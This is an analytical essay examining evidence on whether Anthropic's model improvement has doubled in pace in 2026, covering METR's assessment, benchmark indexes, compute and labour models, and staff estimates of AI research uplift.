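METR was also confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. That seems to rule out the obvious cause of a single jump, which is using far more compute than usual on one model. dprkay first thought this explained why METR had not drawn a jump, then noticed that the statement might cover only the change in slope. If Mythos Preview used no more compute than the trend would predict, it is hard to see why it was so much better than Opus 4.7, unless Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 with much less. The redacted compute data would probably settle this.

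When dprkay left out the Mythos line, recent Opus models improved by 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos line's 27 to 29 points. The two rates can't both last, because the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. dprkay guesses that the Opus models are catching up because Anthropic can now distil Mythos, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output. Catching up is real progress for customers, but it ends when the gap closes. It can only be part of the explanation, since Opus 5.5 and the unreleased Model 3 are already close to the Mythos line.

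dprkay ends up thinking that METR is right about the current pace, but that for much of 2026 the speed-up was more like 1.5 times and the doubling is recent. That would fit Anthropic's lower estimates in September. It would also mean that an average over the year understates how fast Anthropic was moving by the end of it. But the error bars are large, as dprkay admits, and a few noisy scores could have produced the whole pattern.

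### A slow start as an explanation

A ratio can also be high because the earlier period was slow. After METR published its assessment, nostalgebraist (2024) discussed this possibility in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread started in 2024. The argument starts from the public ECI, where the best score across all companies began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and they learn to do so by reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with a reward for correct results).

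Almost all of that speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar in 2024, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, which nostalgebraist can see in the public scores without counting any internal models. On this account, each company doubled its pace once, and the industry's best models did not double theirs twice to reach four times the rate of early 2024. So perhaps Anthropic got large-scale reinforcement learning to work a year after OpenAI did.

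This account explains why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, which the single jump doesn't explain. OpenAI had already sped up during METR's baseline period, so including its models makes the baseline faster. The account is also consistent with METR's main finding, since nostalgebraist agrees that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. But the speedup may have come from Anthropic catching up with a method its rival already had, rather than from its models speeding up its research. The next section discusses the cause.

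The absolute rates fit the account less well. Epoch reported in September that the best public score on its index had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024, after reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's old pace on its own index was 15.5 points a year, which doesn't suggest that the company had missed out on reasoning models. Its recent pace of about 29 points a year is around twice the rate Epoch reported. But Anthropic uses different benchmarks, and a point on its index may be worth less than a point on Epoch's. Without a way to convert between the two scales, the comparison is only a reason for doubt.

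Combining data from several companies can similarly suggest an acceleration when no company has sped up. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026 up to the time of writing. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. The total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it, which didn't require either company to speed up. A record of the best AI model at each date can curve upward for the same reason, when a company that was always improving faster overtakes the leader.

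### What the tests leave out

As models improve, they approach the maximum score on more benchmarks. If a model answers 96% of a test's questions correctly and 3% of the questions have faulty answer keys, its successor can gain hardly anything, however good it is. The index compensates by giving more weight to harder tests, but there are fewer of those, and fewer models have taken them, so each new score becomes less certain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's own evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The second half of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

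Saturation alone is a poor explanation for the doubling, because a ceiling on scores should make recent progress look slower than it was. Saturation could inflate the slope only indirectly, for example if a company added harder tests and the few models that took both old and new tests happened to do badly on the new ones. The AECI is more exposed to such problems than the public index because it uses internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't inspect.

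A more serious doubt is whether progress has sped up as much on messier work as on the gradable tasks that fill most benchmarks. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can reward the right answer, so companies train their models hardest on the sort of task that the index measures. According to METR's *Notes*, its researchers looked in March at AI agents' code changes that had fixed a known bug and passed automatic tests. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them.

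That finding is about a gap at one moment, and a gap can stay constant while performance on both kinds of work improves. Undermining the doubling would require evidence that AI is improving more slowly on messy work than on graded work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) offers some. It compares time horizons projected from ECI scores with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizon is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizon inside OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

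The growth rate matters more to Anthropic's case than the 33-fold gap, which could have been there all along. But Naam's data come from two other companies and cover a few months. People also give AI harder jobs as it gets better, and failures on those jobs can make a model's performance at work appear to improve more slowly than its abilities. His comparison makes it risky to convert index points into the length of a real project, but it is weaker evidence on whether Anthropic's pace has doubled on the tasks METR had in mind.

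### Measures from outside

Time horizons are another measure of the pace of progress, though they cover the whole industry, not just Anthropic. METR originally estimated that they doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. An early 2026 article, *METR Time Horizons*, reports that for models released in 2024 and 2025 the doubling time had halved to about three and a half months, which is growth of roughly 10-fold a year.

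The task lengths are uncertain because METR has to estimate how long each task takes a person. It averages the times of people who succeeded and treats the result as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. Counting failed human attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the difference between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that affects all models alike moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope, so claims about pace are more reliable than claims about how long a task AI can handle. The slope could still be biased if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data from METR.

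The speed-up in time horizons dates from 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* covers four measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizons, and reports a clear acceleration in several of them. That acceleration also dates from 2024, apparently from when companies released the first reasoning models, though the paper notes that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Both results support nostalgebraist's history of the industry. They also show that the pace of benchmark progress can double and stay at the new level, since the faster trend of 2024 lasted. Neither is independent evidence of a second change at Anthropic a year later.

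In an August note, "Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?", Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. A company can't train its models to do well on a count of new security flaws the way it can on a benchmark. But the count also rises when more people look for flaws, and it lags behind the models that helped, because discoveries take time to make and publish. The records therefore reflect the effects of models from a year earlier, while Anthropic's warning was mostly about models it had yet to release.

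The newest public scores came out a few days after METR's assessment. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, a record 174 on the ECI, up from the previous best of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the industry's usual 14 points a year, a 5-point gain takes about four months, and Epoch noted that the new score was above the earlier trend. A score like this would be expected if Anthropic has sped up, but a single high score could also be a one-time jump.

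By 17 November Epoch had found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before and OpenAI isn't, Anthropic should soon pull ahead. If Anthropic gains 29 points a year and OpenAI gains 14, and a point is worth about the same on both indexes, Anthropic would lead by 7 points after six months. Anthropic could have doubled its pace and still only been level in November if it started from behind, as nostalgebraist thinks it did. If the two companies are still level next summer, either OpenAI has sped up too or Anthropic's faster pace hasn't lasted.

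## How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Anthropic's threshold requires that AI plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, because a company can also double its pace without its models' help. The industry seems to have done so in 2024, when companies began to train reasoning models. Epoch AI found that these models' scores made a one-time jump and also rose two to three times as fast as those of models without reasoning. It is hard to name a single cause, because companies expanded reinforcement learning and let models use more compute on each answer at about the same time. It is also hard to name a single cause for Anthropic's later speed-up, and outsiders have much less data on it.

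### Telling the causes apart

Training compute can help explain why Anthropic's models began to improve faster only if the compute also began to grow faster. If Anthropic tripled it every year both before and after October 2025, that growth would help explain why the models kept improving, but not why the pace increased. The same is true of staff and of experiment compute, the computation researchers use to test ideas before putting them into a model.

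| Possible cause | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| More training compute | The newest models used more compute than the earlier trend would predict |
| More staff | Headcount began to grow faster, some months before the scores did |
| A new training method | Scores sped up when the company adopted the method, mostly in the skills it trains |
| More experiment compute | Researchers ran more tests, or larger ones, than before |
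| AI doing research work | Progress sped up again each time staff got access to a stronger model, mostly in work the model could do |

These causes usually occur together. A company with a much better coding model is likely to hire people to use it, buy computers for their experiments and try training methods that used to be too much trouble, all within a few months. The cleanest way to separate the effects of each cause would be to take Claude away from a random half of Anthropic's research teams and measure how much less those teams achieved, but a company competing with rivals is unlikely to try this.

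METR has run smaller trials with individual software developers. But METR (2026) reported in February that such trials were becoming unreliable because developers declined to work without AI. Those who decline probably gain the most from AI, so the trials would tend to understate its effect. Even a perfect trial would measure how fast developers finish their tasks, which is only indirectly related to how fast a company's models improve.

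### METR's estimate of 80%

At Anthropic, METR used records and interviews rather than an experiment. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what the company provided, which includes metrics on pretraining (the first phase, in which a model learns from a huge body of text) and reinforcement learning, and analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. By October 2026, METR thought AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. Brinsa notes that METR called this figure subjective and substantially uncertain. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) wrote only that METR's researchers believed AI's help was much of the reason for the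 acceleration, which conveys the uncertainty better than a bare percentage.

The 80% applies only to October 2026. According to Cotra, METR thinks that the pace may have picked up for a mix of reasons, but that AI is probably the large majority of the reason it is still so fast. One plausible history is that Anthropic got large-scale reinforcement learning to work in late 2025 and made quick gains from it, and that as the easy gains ran out, Claude became good enough to make up the difference. In that case, nostalgebraist could be right that Anthropic first sped up by catching up with a method OpenAI already had, and METR could still be right about October.

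But a new method can also keep progress fast for a long time, as reasoning models have done across the industry since 2024. Reinforcement learning might have sustained a faster trend at Anthropic for a single year. So the lack of a slowdown at Anthropic by October 2026 doesn't show that AI had replaced the original cause of the speed-up.

METR may well have had better grounds. It saw estimates of algorithmic progress, for example, which could show whether the gains came from one big change in training or from a growing number of small ones. The second pattern would fit AI assistance better. But Anthropic redacted those estimates, and METR published no breakdown of AI's contribution to each stage of training, according to Bot Mutiny. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted report, writes that METR's reasons for crediting AI were redacted too.

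Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had not agreed on how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher recalled that nobody used to run some experiments because coding a single idea took a day or two, and said that people now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

The second researcher's view is hard to reconcile with METR's, because if hiring was the largest single cause, AI can't have been responsible for more than half of the acceleration. The two views are compatible only if they refer to different periods, for instance if the researcher was thinking mainly of late 2025. METR had headcount data as well as the interviews, which is a reason to give its judgement more weight than one employee's. But METR spoke to only about fifteen people, and people who do this work every day disagree about the main cause of the acceleration,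 which suggests that the evidence is inconclusive.

Even if the 80% figure is right, it mostly reflects AI helping human researchers, which counts under Anthropic's policy. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

### Experiments need machines

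Researchers who now try far more ideas also need more compute to test them. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that doesn't by itself rule out faster growth in experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, bases the main objection to the 80% figure on this difference. He argues that if AI makes researchers faster, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute, since ideas that nobody can test are of little use. When he counts that extra compute as a separate cause, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

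Tadepalli uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

where labour includes the work of both people and AI. If labour and experiment compute both double, the rate of progress doubles. If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and nothing else changes, progress runs at 2^0.55, or about 1.46 times the old rate. If the company doubles its experiment compute and leaves labour alone, the figure is 2^0.45, or about 1.37.

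So AI alone would supply 46% of the increase and extra compute alone 37%. The remaining 17% appears only when both rise together, and the formula doesn't determine which should get credit for it. AI's share is 46% if we measure it by adding AI to the old situation. If we instead remove AI from the new situation, progress would fall from 2 to 1.37 times the old rate, which makes AI's share 63%. Whether AI was responsible for most of the speed-up therefore depends on how we measure its share.

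Anthropic's policy is closer to the second way of counting, since it depends on how fast progress would be without significant help from AI. But it excludes acceleration from extra compute, and it doesn't explain how to treat compute that a company buys because AI has made its researchers faster.

Tadepalli says that his main result doesn't depend on this particular equation. The result does depend on how much experiment compute actually grew. Chips have been scarce, so a company with an incentive to buy more machines may not have been able to get them. Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-term contracts in the third quarter suggest that it was buying compute in a hurry, but much of that compute could have gone to serving customers. If experiment compute grew no faster than before, the objection is much weaker. Tadepalli had earlier worked through how AI's help alone might produce enough acceleration.

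If he is right about the machines, regulators could slow AI progress by restricting the compute that companies use for research, without having to control how researchers use AI. He sees his result as an argument for that kind of rule.

### What Anthropic has published about Claude's work

Anthropic reported in its October filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. A month before the filing, Anthropic had estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

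The 90% figure measures how much of the code Claude wrote, not how valuable that code was. Code counts as Claude's even if an engineer decided what the program should do, described it in a few sentences, and rejected two attempts before accepting a third. The share also has little room left to grow, and it could rise from 90% to 99% whether the models were improving much faster or no faster at all.

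The 45-fold increase in each engineer's output since 2024 is also hard to reconcile with Claude writing "over 90%" of the code. If people still write a tenth of it, they write 4.5 times as much by hand as they did in 2024, when they had little help from AI, which seems unlikely. For people to write no more by hand than they did then, Claude's share would have to be about 98%. That is possible, since Anthropic said only "over 90%", but the two figures may also count code differently. Either way, it would be a mistake to multiply them and treat the result as a measure of research.

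In June, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the count measures quantity and not quality. One quarter later it reported a figure of more than 45 times. If both figures count roughly the same thing, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter. The pace at which Anthropic's models improved did not increase by anything close to that much.

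The difference has ordinary causes. AI may use more lines than a person would for the same job, and because code now takes less effort to produce, people build things they wouldn't have written themselves, such as a chart they look at once. If Claude's code is twice as long as it needs to be, 45 times as many lines do 22.5 times as many jobs. If only one in ten of those jobs is as valuable as the work engineers did before, and the rest are worth a tenth as much, the total value is a little over four times the old level. These assumptions are invented but not extreme, and they remove about nine tenths of the apparent gain.

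When AI speeds up engineering, overall AI progress speeds up by less. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* assumes that engineers work 1.6 times as fast with AI, but estimates that AI progress overall is only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast. According to the essay, this is because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are only one source of progress.

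The timing of the rise in code output is more informative than its size. Anthropic says output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. It rose more steeply in 2026 as models began to work alone for longer. Scores on the company's internal index, the AECI, stayed on their earlier trend until late 2025, so code output must have been rising for some time before the models began to improve faster. Research takes time to reach a finished model, which could explain the delay. This is the sequence one would expect if AI caused the speed-up, but a new training method introduced in late 2025 would explain it just as well.

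The 26% figure is more relevant to this question because it covers research decisions as well as code. Anthropic produced it by having its own models rate how much of the work Claude had led, under human supervision. A model that overrates Claude's role would inflate the figure, though a constant bias would not produce a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. The ratings could also change if newer models did the rating or staff began to describe their work differently.

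Claude's share of the work can grow without people doing any less. Suppose Anthropic's staff led 100 projects in February and still lead 100 in August, while Claude now leads 35 more. Claude's share is then 35 out of 135, or 26%, however much those 35 projects contribute to progress. Progress barely changes if they are experiments that nobody had thought worth the time, but it changes a great deal if one of them produces a much better way to train models.

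The February figure is some evidence about the cause, because Anthropic's models had already begun to improve faster in late 2025, when Claude can hardly have been leading any research. Any contribution from AI in those first months must have come almost entirely from helping people with work they led themselves. This fits METR's view that other causes were important at the start, and the doubts some outsiders had in the spring about how much Claude was helping. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* said it was very unlikely that AI was as useful to the company as having its employees work four times as fast.

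Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the rest of the work will be about as easy for Claude to take over as the first quarter was. Companies usually automate the easiest work first, so the last part could take much longer.

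### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

People who disagree about the threshold mostly have the same evidence but read the policy's two conditions differently. Under part (a), Anthropic has to "observe or expect" a doubling, and under part (b), AI has to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of it.

Cotra thinks a doubling has already been observed and concludes that the company has apparently crossed the threshold. In her view, METR's estimate of about twice the old pace meets part (a), and METR's judgement about AI meets part (b). Part (b) is easier to establish. Even if Tadepalli is right that AI's share is a little under half, most people would call that substantial, and the policy requires only that a substantial share be plausible.

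The case under part (a) is less secure because Cotra leaves out one of the policy's two baselines, the pace the company would expect now without AI. Compared with that baseline, a doubled pace is only 1.67 times as fast if AI accounts for 80% of the increase, and 1.33 times if it accounts for half. If the policy is read literally, a low estimate of AI's share therefore weakens the case under part (a) even when it is high enough for part (b). The ratio would be higher if research had been getting harder, since progress without AI would then have slowed.

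METR made a weaker claim about an earlier date, that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Someone could accept this and still think Anthropic was right to wait.

Nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, so this account mostly raises doubts about part (b), not part (a). If most of the speed-up came from Anthropic adopting reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, AI's contribution might be too small to count as substantial. The policy also requires that the trend be expected to lead to even greater acceleration, and there would be less reason to expect that. Dprkay instead challenges part (a), with a lower estimate of about 1.6 times the old pace, plus a jump. Either could be right even if Claude is speeding up research at Anthropic.

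During this debate, Anthropic went from writing on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the definition to writing on 10 November that it had met it. Between those dates, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, responded to METR's assessment. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and, in a post that Brinsa quotes, that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much".

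That uncertainty is compatible with part (b), which doesn't require an exact share. It is harder to reconcile with a firm finding under part (a), unless the finding depends on the word "expect". Anthropic's 10 November explanation suggests it does, since the company relied partly on what it expected from future models.

Even if reinforcement learning caused most of the acceleration since October 2025, Anthropic could still have met its definition through its forecast for the next models. That forecast is harder to dispute than a measurement, and arguments about the past year would matter only as evidence of how much AI is likely to contribute next. The AECI used to rise by about 15.5 points a year, so the forecast implies a gain of at least 31 points over a year of work with those models, and a gain of 20 would mean that Anthropic had expected too much.

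## How much faster researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the pace at which Anthropic's models improve, it must have made the company's researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra estimates the necessary labour uplift at about ten, meaning that researchers without AI would have to work about ten times as fast to get the same work done. Outsiders can't see most of the evidence behind METR's estimate of a doubling, but they can ask whether an uplift of that size is believable.

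### From overall progress to better methods

Cotra measures capabilities by effective compute, which is training compute times the accumulated compute multipliers. A compute multiplier is an improvement in method that achieves the same result with less training compute. For example, a new way of preparing data that lets a company train an equally good model with half the compute is a multiplier of two.

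Working faster lets researchers find multipliers sooner, but it doesn't speed up chip deliveries. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, so better methods must account for all of the acceleration.

Let *c* now stand for the yearly growth in effective compute that comes from training compute, and *a* for the growth that comes from compute multipliers. Both are logarithms, so they add where the underlying quantities multiply. The old pace is *c* + *a*. If the total doubles while *c* stays the same, multipliers have to grow at

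2(*c* + *a*) − *c* = 2*a* + *c*

which is 2 + *c*/*a* times their old rate. When compute and methods contribute equally, as in the policy's 9-fold example, the factor is 3. When methods contribute twice as much as compute, the factor is 2.5.

Most published guesses fall in this range. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Tom Davidson guessed that software had driven about half of AI progress over the previous five years, which gives a factor of 3. Redwood Research assumes two thirds, which gives 2.5. The growth rates Anthropic published in its 2025 policy give about 2.7.

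These guesses could all be wrong, since Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress almost tenfold. The factor is always above 2, but it could be much higher, reaching 5 if compute contributed three times as much as methods. Epoch AI also says that much of the measured gain may come from a few changes that work better at larger scale. In that case *a* partly depends on *c*, and a company can't triple its rate of improvement just by having its researchers work faster.

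### From better methods to faster people

Researchers also need compute for experiments to test their ideas. Cotra assumes labour and experiment compute are about equally important, so the rate at which researchers find multipliers is proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute follows its previous trend, researchers have to do 9 times the work to find multipliers 3 times as fast, and about 6 times the work to find them 2.5 times as fast.

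The square root is a convenient choice, not a measurement. If the exponent on labour is *p*, then speeding up the multipliers by a factor *F* takes *F*^(1/*p*) times the labour, and the answer changes a lot with *p*:

| Exponent on labour | Labour uplift if multipliers must come 2.5 times as fast | If they must come 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.55 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 9 |
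| 0.3 | 21 | 39 |

Redwood Research uses 0.55 and considers both 0.7 and 0.3 "somewhat plausible". AI researchers may lean toward the low end. Most of those interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the time experiments take to run would be the main constraint. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for machines, so extra thinking would not speed things up enormously.

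If the exponent is low, someone who is sure that AI caused the doubling should conclude that Anthropic's researchers have become vastly faster. But anyone who finds a 39-fold uplift absurd should conclude that AI did not cause the doubling, or at least not only by helping researchers.

METR attributes only about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Adding that share to the old pace raises it from 1 to 1.8, so multipliers have to arrive 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast, and the square-root rule gives a labour uplift of about 5 to 7. But labour uplift compares today's work with what the same people would do today without AI. The other causes of the speed-up would still be operating, so the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, and the uplift is only about 4 to 5. Cotra allows for such doubts by widening her factor to between 2 and 3, which gives a range of 4 to 9.

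The uncertainty about the doubling itself has a bigger effect on the required uplift. METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the old one. If AI caused all of the change, a pace 1.3 times the old one would require an uplift of 2 to 3, while a pace 3 times the old one would require 16 to 25.

### Why Cotra settles on ten

These calculations apply to the moment when the pace first doubles. Compute multipliers get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Before AI helped much, Anthropic's growing staff and supply of machines roughly made up for this, and the pace held steady. A company that finds multipliers 2.5 times as fast reaches the hard ones before its staff and supply of machines have grown enough to compensate. AI has to make up the difference, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore raises her estimate of the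 required uplift to about ten for a company several months into accelerated progress, and says that substantially more or less is plausible.

A rough calculation suggests that ten is, if anything, too low. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, writes in *Because 8 ≈ e²* that compute is tripling every year. If this holds for experiment compute, and leaving hiring aside, a company six months ahead of schedule lacks half a year's compute growth, a factor of √3, or about 1.7. If labour and compute count equally, it needs 1.7 times as much labour to compensate, which raises Cotra's 6 to 11 and her 9 to 16.

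At 2.5 times the old rate, a company gets six months ahead of the old trend in four months. After a year it would be 18 months ahead and would need an uplift of more than 30. An uplift of ten therefore makes sense only if AI became the main cause fairly recently, or if ideas get harder to find more slowly than this calculation assumes. The first possibility fits METR's view that other factors played a large role in late 2025.

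### Ten times as fast or ten times as many

Cotra asks readers to picture researchers in a "time warp bubble", living through ten days for every day that passes outside. They think, read, talk and type ten times as fast. Training runs don't speed up, so a one-day run seems to them to last ten days, which is why shortages of machines hold back fast researchers so much.

Redwood Research calls this serial labour acceleration, and distinguishes it from having ten times as many people with similar skills. A larger staff is much less useful because people have to divide up the work, explain it to each other and wait for each other's results. Often nobody can design the second experiment until the first has finished, but one very fast researcher can do ten such steps in order.

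Suppose a company with ten times as many researchers makes progress only three times as fast. If the next tenfold increase has the same effect, the company would need a hundred times its original research staff to make progress nine times as fast. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring more people, no matter how many.

AI agents look more like extra staff than faster staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. An agent may get more done in an hour than a person, so the uplift could be larger than this ratio suggests. But the study also found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

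That makes an uplift of ten hard to reach, because almost every part of the job would have to speed up. If a fifth of a researcher's old work still has to be done at human speed, the researcher can't become more than five times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. Anthropic's staff can get around this by reading less, or by building tools that monitor the agents for them, as many now do.

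A single uplift number also doesn't show how AI changes the kind of work people do. A reader commenting on the Redwood Research post points out that sped-up people without AI would still write less code than ordinary people with it, because writing code by hand would still be slow compared with their other tasks, and they would spend the time on other things. Anyone who gives a single uplift figure has to judge that two quite different sets of work are worth the same.

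### What Anthropic's staff say

Staff estimates have risen quickly. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, who reported a productivity gain of 50%, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. In March 2026, the median respondent in a Slack poll of 130 staff said AI had multiplied their output by four. By the autumn, Cotra writes, staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12x from internal models, which she notes is surprisingly close to her figure of ten.

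The match is weaker evidence than it looks. Cotra's range is so wide that a poll result of 5 or 20 would also have seemed to fit. Staff also probably answered a different question from hers. In the August 2025 survey, 27% of the work people did with Claude was tasks they would not otherwise have done. Such tasks can raise people's reported speed much more than the value of their work.

METR (2026) tried to separate the two questions by surveying 349 technical workers, most of them outside the AI companies, between February and April. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. METR's own staff gave lower answers on value than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged this before. Seven people answered that AI made their work at least ten times as valuable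 on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

If Anthropic's staff were reporting speed, and the gap between speed and value in METR's survey also applied to them, an answer of 12 would mean they were producing about 6 to 8 times as much value. This is only a rough correction, because METR's respondents were not a random sample and Anthropic's staff have better models and more practice.

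Anthropic's smaller surveys have had problems too. The system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each relied on a survey of fewer than 20 people. METR reviewed the February Risk Report, objected to the size and framing of the report's survey, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

### Redwood's argument about a fourfold uplift

Redwood Research examined the March poll in April, after Anthropic published it in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that it took the fourfold figure seriously, but that doubling overall progress would require an uplift roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research thought the fourfold figure was probably too high, and that Anthropic's estimate of the uplift needed to double progress certainly didn't match the prediction of Redwood's own model.

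With a true labour uplift of 4 and an exponent of 0.55, multipliers would arrive about 2.15 times as fast. Methods account for two thirds of progress in this model, so overall progress would be ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75 times as fast as before. That was already close to Anthropic's threshold. Redwood Research found an uplift of 4 very unlikely and guessed, with low confidence, that the real uplift was about 1.55. That same spring, Todd also thought AI's help to researchers was probably too small to explain Mythos Preview.

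The same model requires an uplift of about 5.3 for a doubling, and Redwood Research understood that the AI Futures Project's model would require about 8. Anthropic's answer works out at about 40, which is hard to get without assuming that labour matters little. An exponent of 0.3, with equal contributions from compute and methods, would produce that figure. If Anthropic was right in April, its staff's later answer of 12 is far too low to explain a doubling, because under those assumptions it would make overall progress only about 1.55 times as fast.

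Redwood Research's scepticism about the polls is easier to reconcile with METR's result. If the real uplift in March was 1.55 when staff reported 4, they were overstating it by a factor of about 2.6. If they overstated the autumn figure of 12 by the same factor, the real uplift was 4.7, which in Redwood Research's model gives a pace 1.9 times the old one, the same as METR measured. Nobody knows whether the overstatement stayed constant, but AI could have caused most of the doubling even if the polls were far off.

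### METR's trials

The best reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed-up is a trial METR ran in early 2025. METR randomly chose which tasks 16 open-source developers could use AI for. Afterwards the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

The slowdown itself matters little now, because the developers used much weaker models and Kwa blames part of the effect on their inexperience with AI, which Anthropic's staff don't share. The misjudgement may persist, because it's hard to know how long a job would have taken without AI. If Anthropic's staff overstated their speed in the same proportion, an uplift of 12 would really be 8. That is a large error, but 8 would still be enough for a doubling on most of the assumptions in the table.

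METR's second trial, in late 2025, ran into trouble because some developers declined to work without AI. METR's newest design avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, tested how quickly participants could make a fine-tuning script (a program that adapts an existing model) run faster. Participants had eight hours of their own working time, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

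The fixed task removes one of the main flaws of the polls, since nobody can inflate the result by doing extra work of little value. But the pilot measured the gain from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, not the gain over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 already made people twice as fast at this task, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast. Making a script run faster is also unusually well suited to AI, because a timer shows at once whether a change has worked, so the uplift on this task is probably higher than on research as a whole.

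### An estimate from code

Kwa tried to estimate the uplift without relying on researchers' own reports of their speed. He started from the eightfold rise in code output that Anthropic had reported for the second quarter of 2026. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI has not sped up the other half, the simplest formula gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

The formula assumes that coding can replace other research work to a particular degree, but Kwa found that the choice of degree hardly affects the result. If the two are poor substitutes, researchers spend less of their time coding as it gets faster, so AI must have made coding 23 times as fast for total output to rise eightfold, and the researchers have gained a lot of time for everything else. If the two are good substitutes, researchers code most of the day, and a speed-up of about 5 is enough. The uplift is 2.75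 in the first case and 2.91 in the second. These results are close only because 8 happens to be near *e*² (about 7.4), where the assumption has almost no effect.

The quality of the code matters more. If AI mostly speeds up unimportant code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. In METR's early trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Correcting for a mid-range amount of padding lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. His colleague Nate Rush thought that padding and nearly worthless code could together reduce the eightfold increase to about 2.5-fold, at which point the argument "falls apart". Kwa's best guess was about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and he noted that help with other work would raise it.

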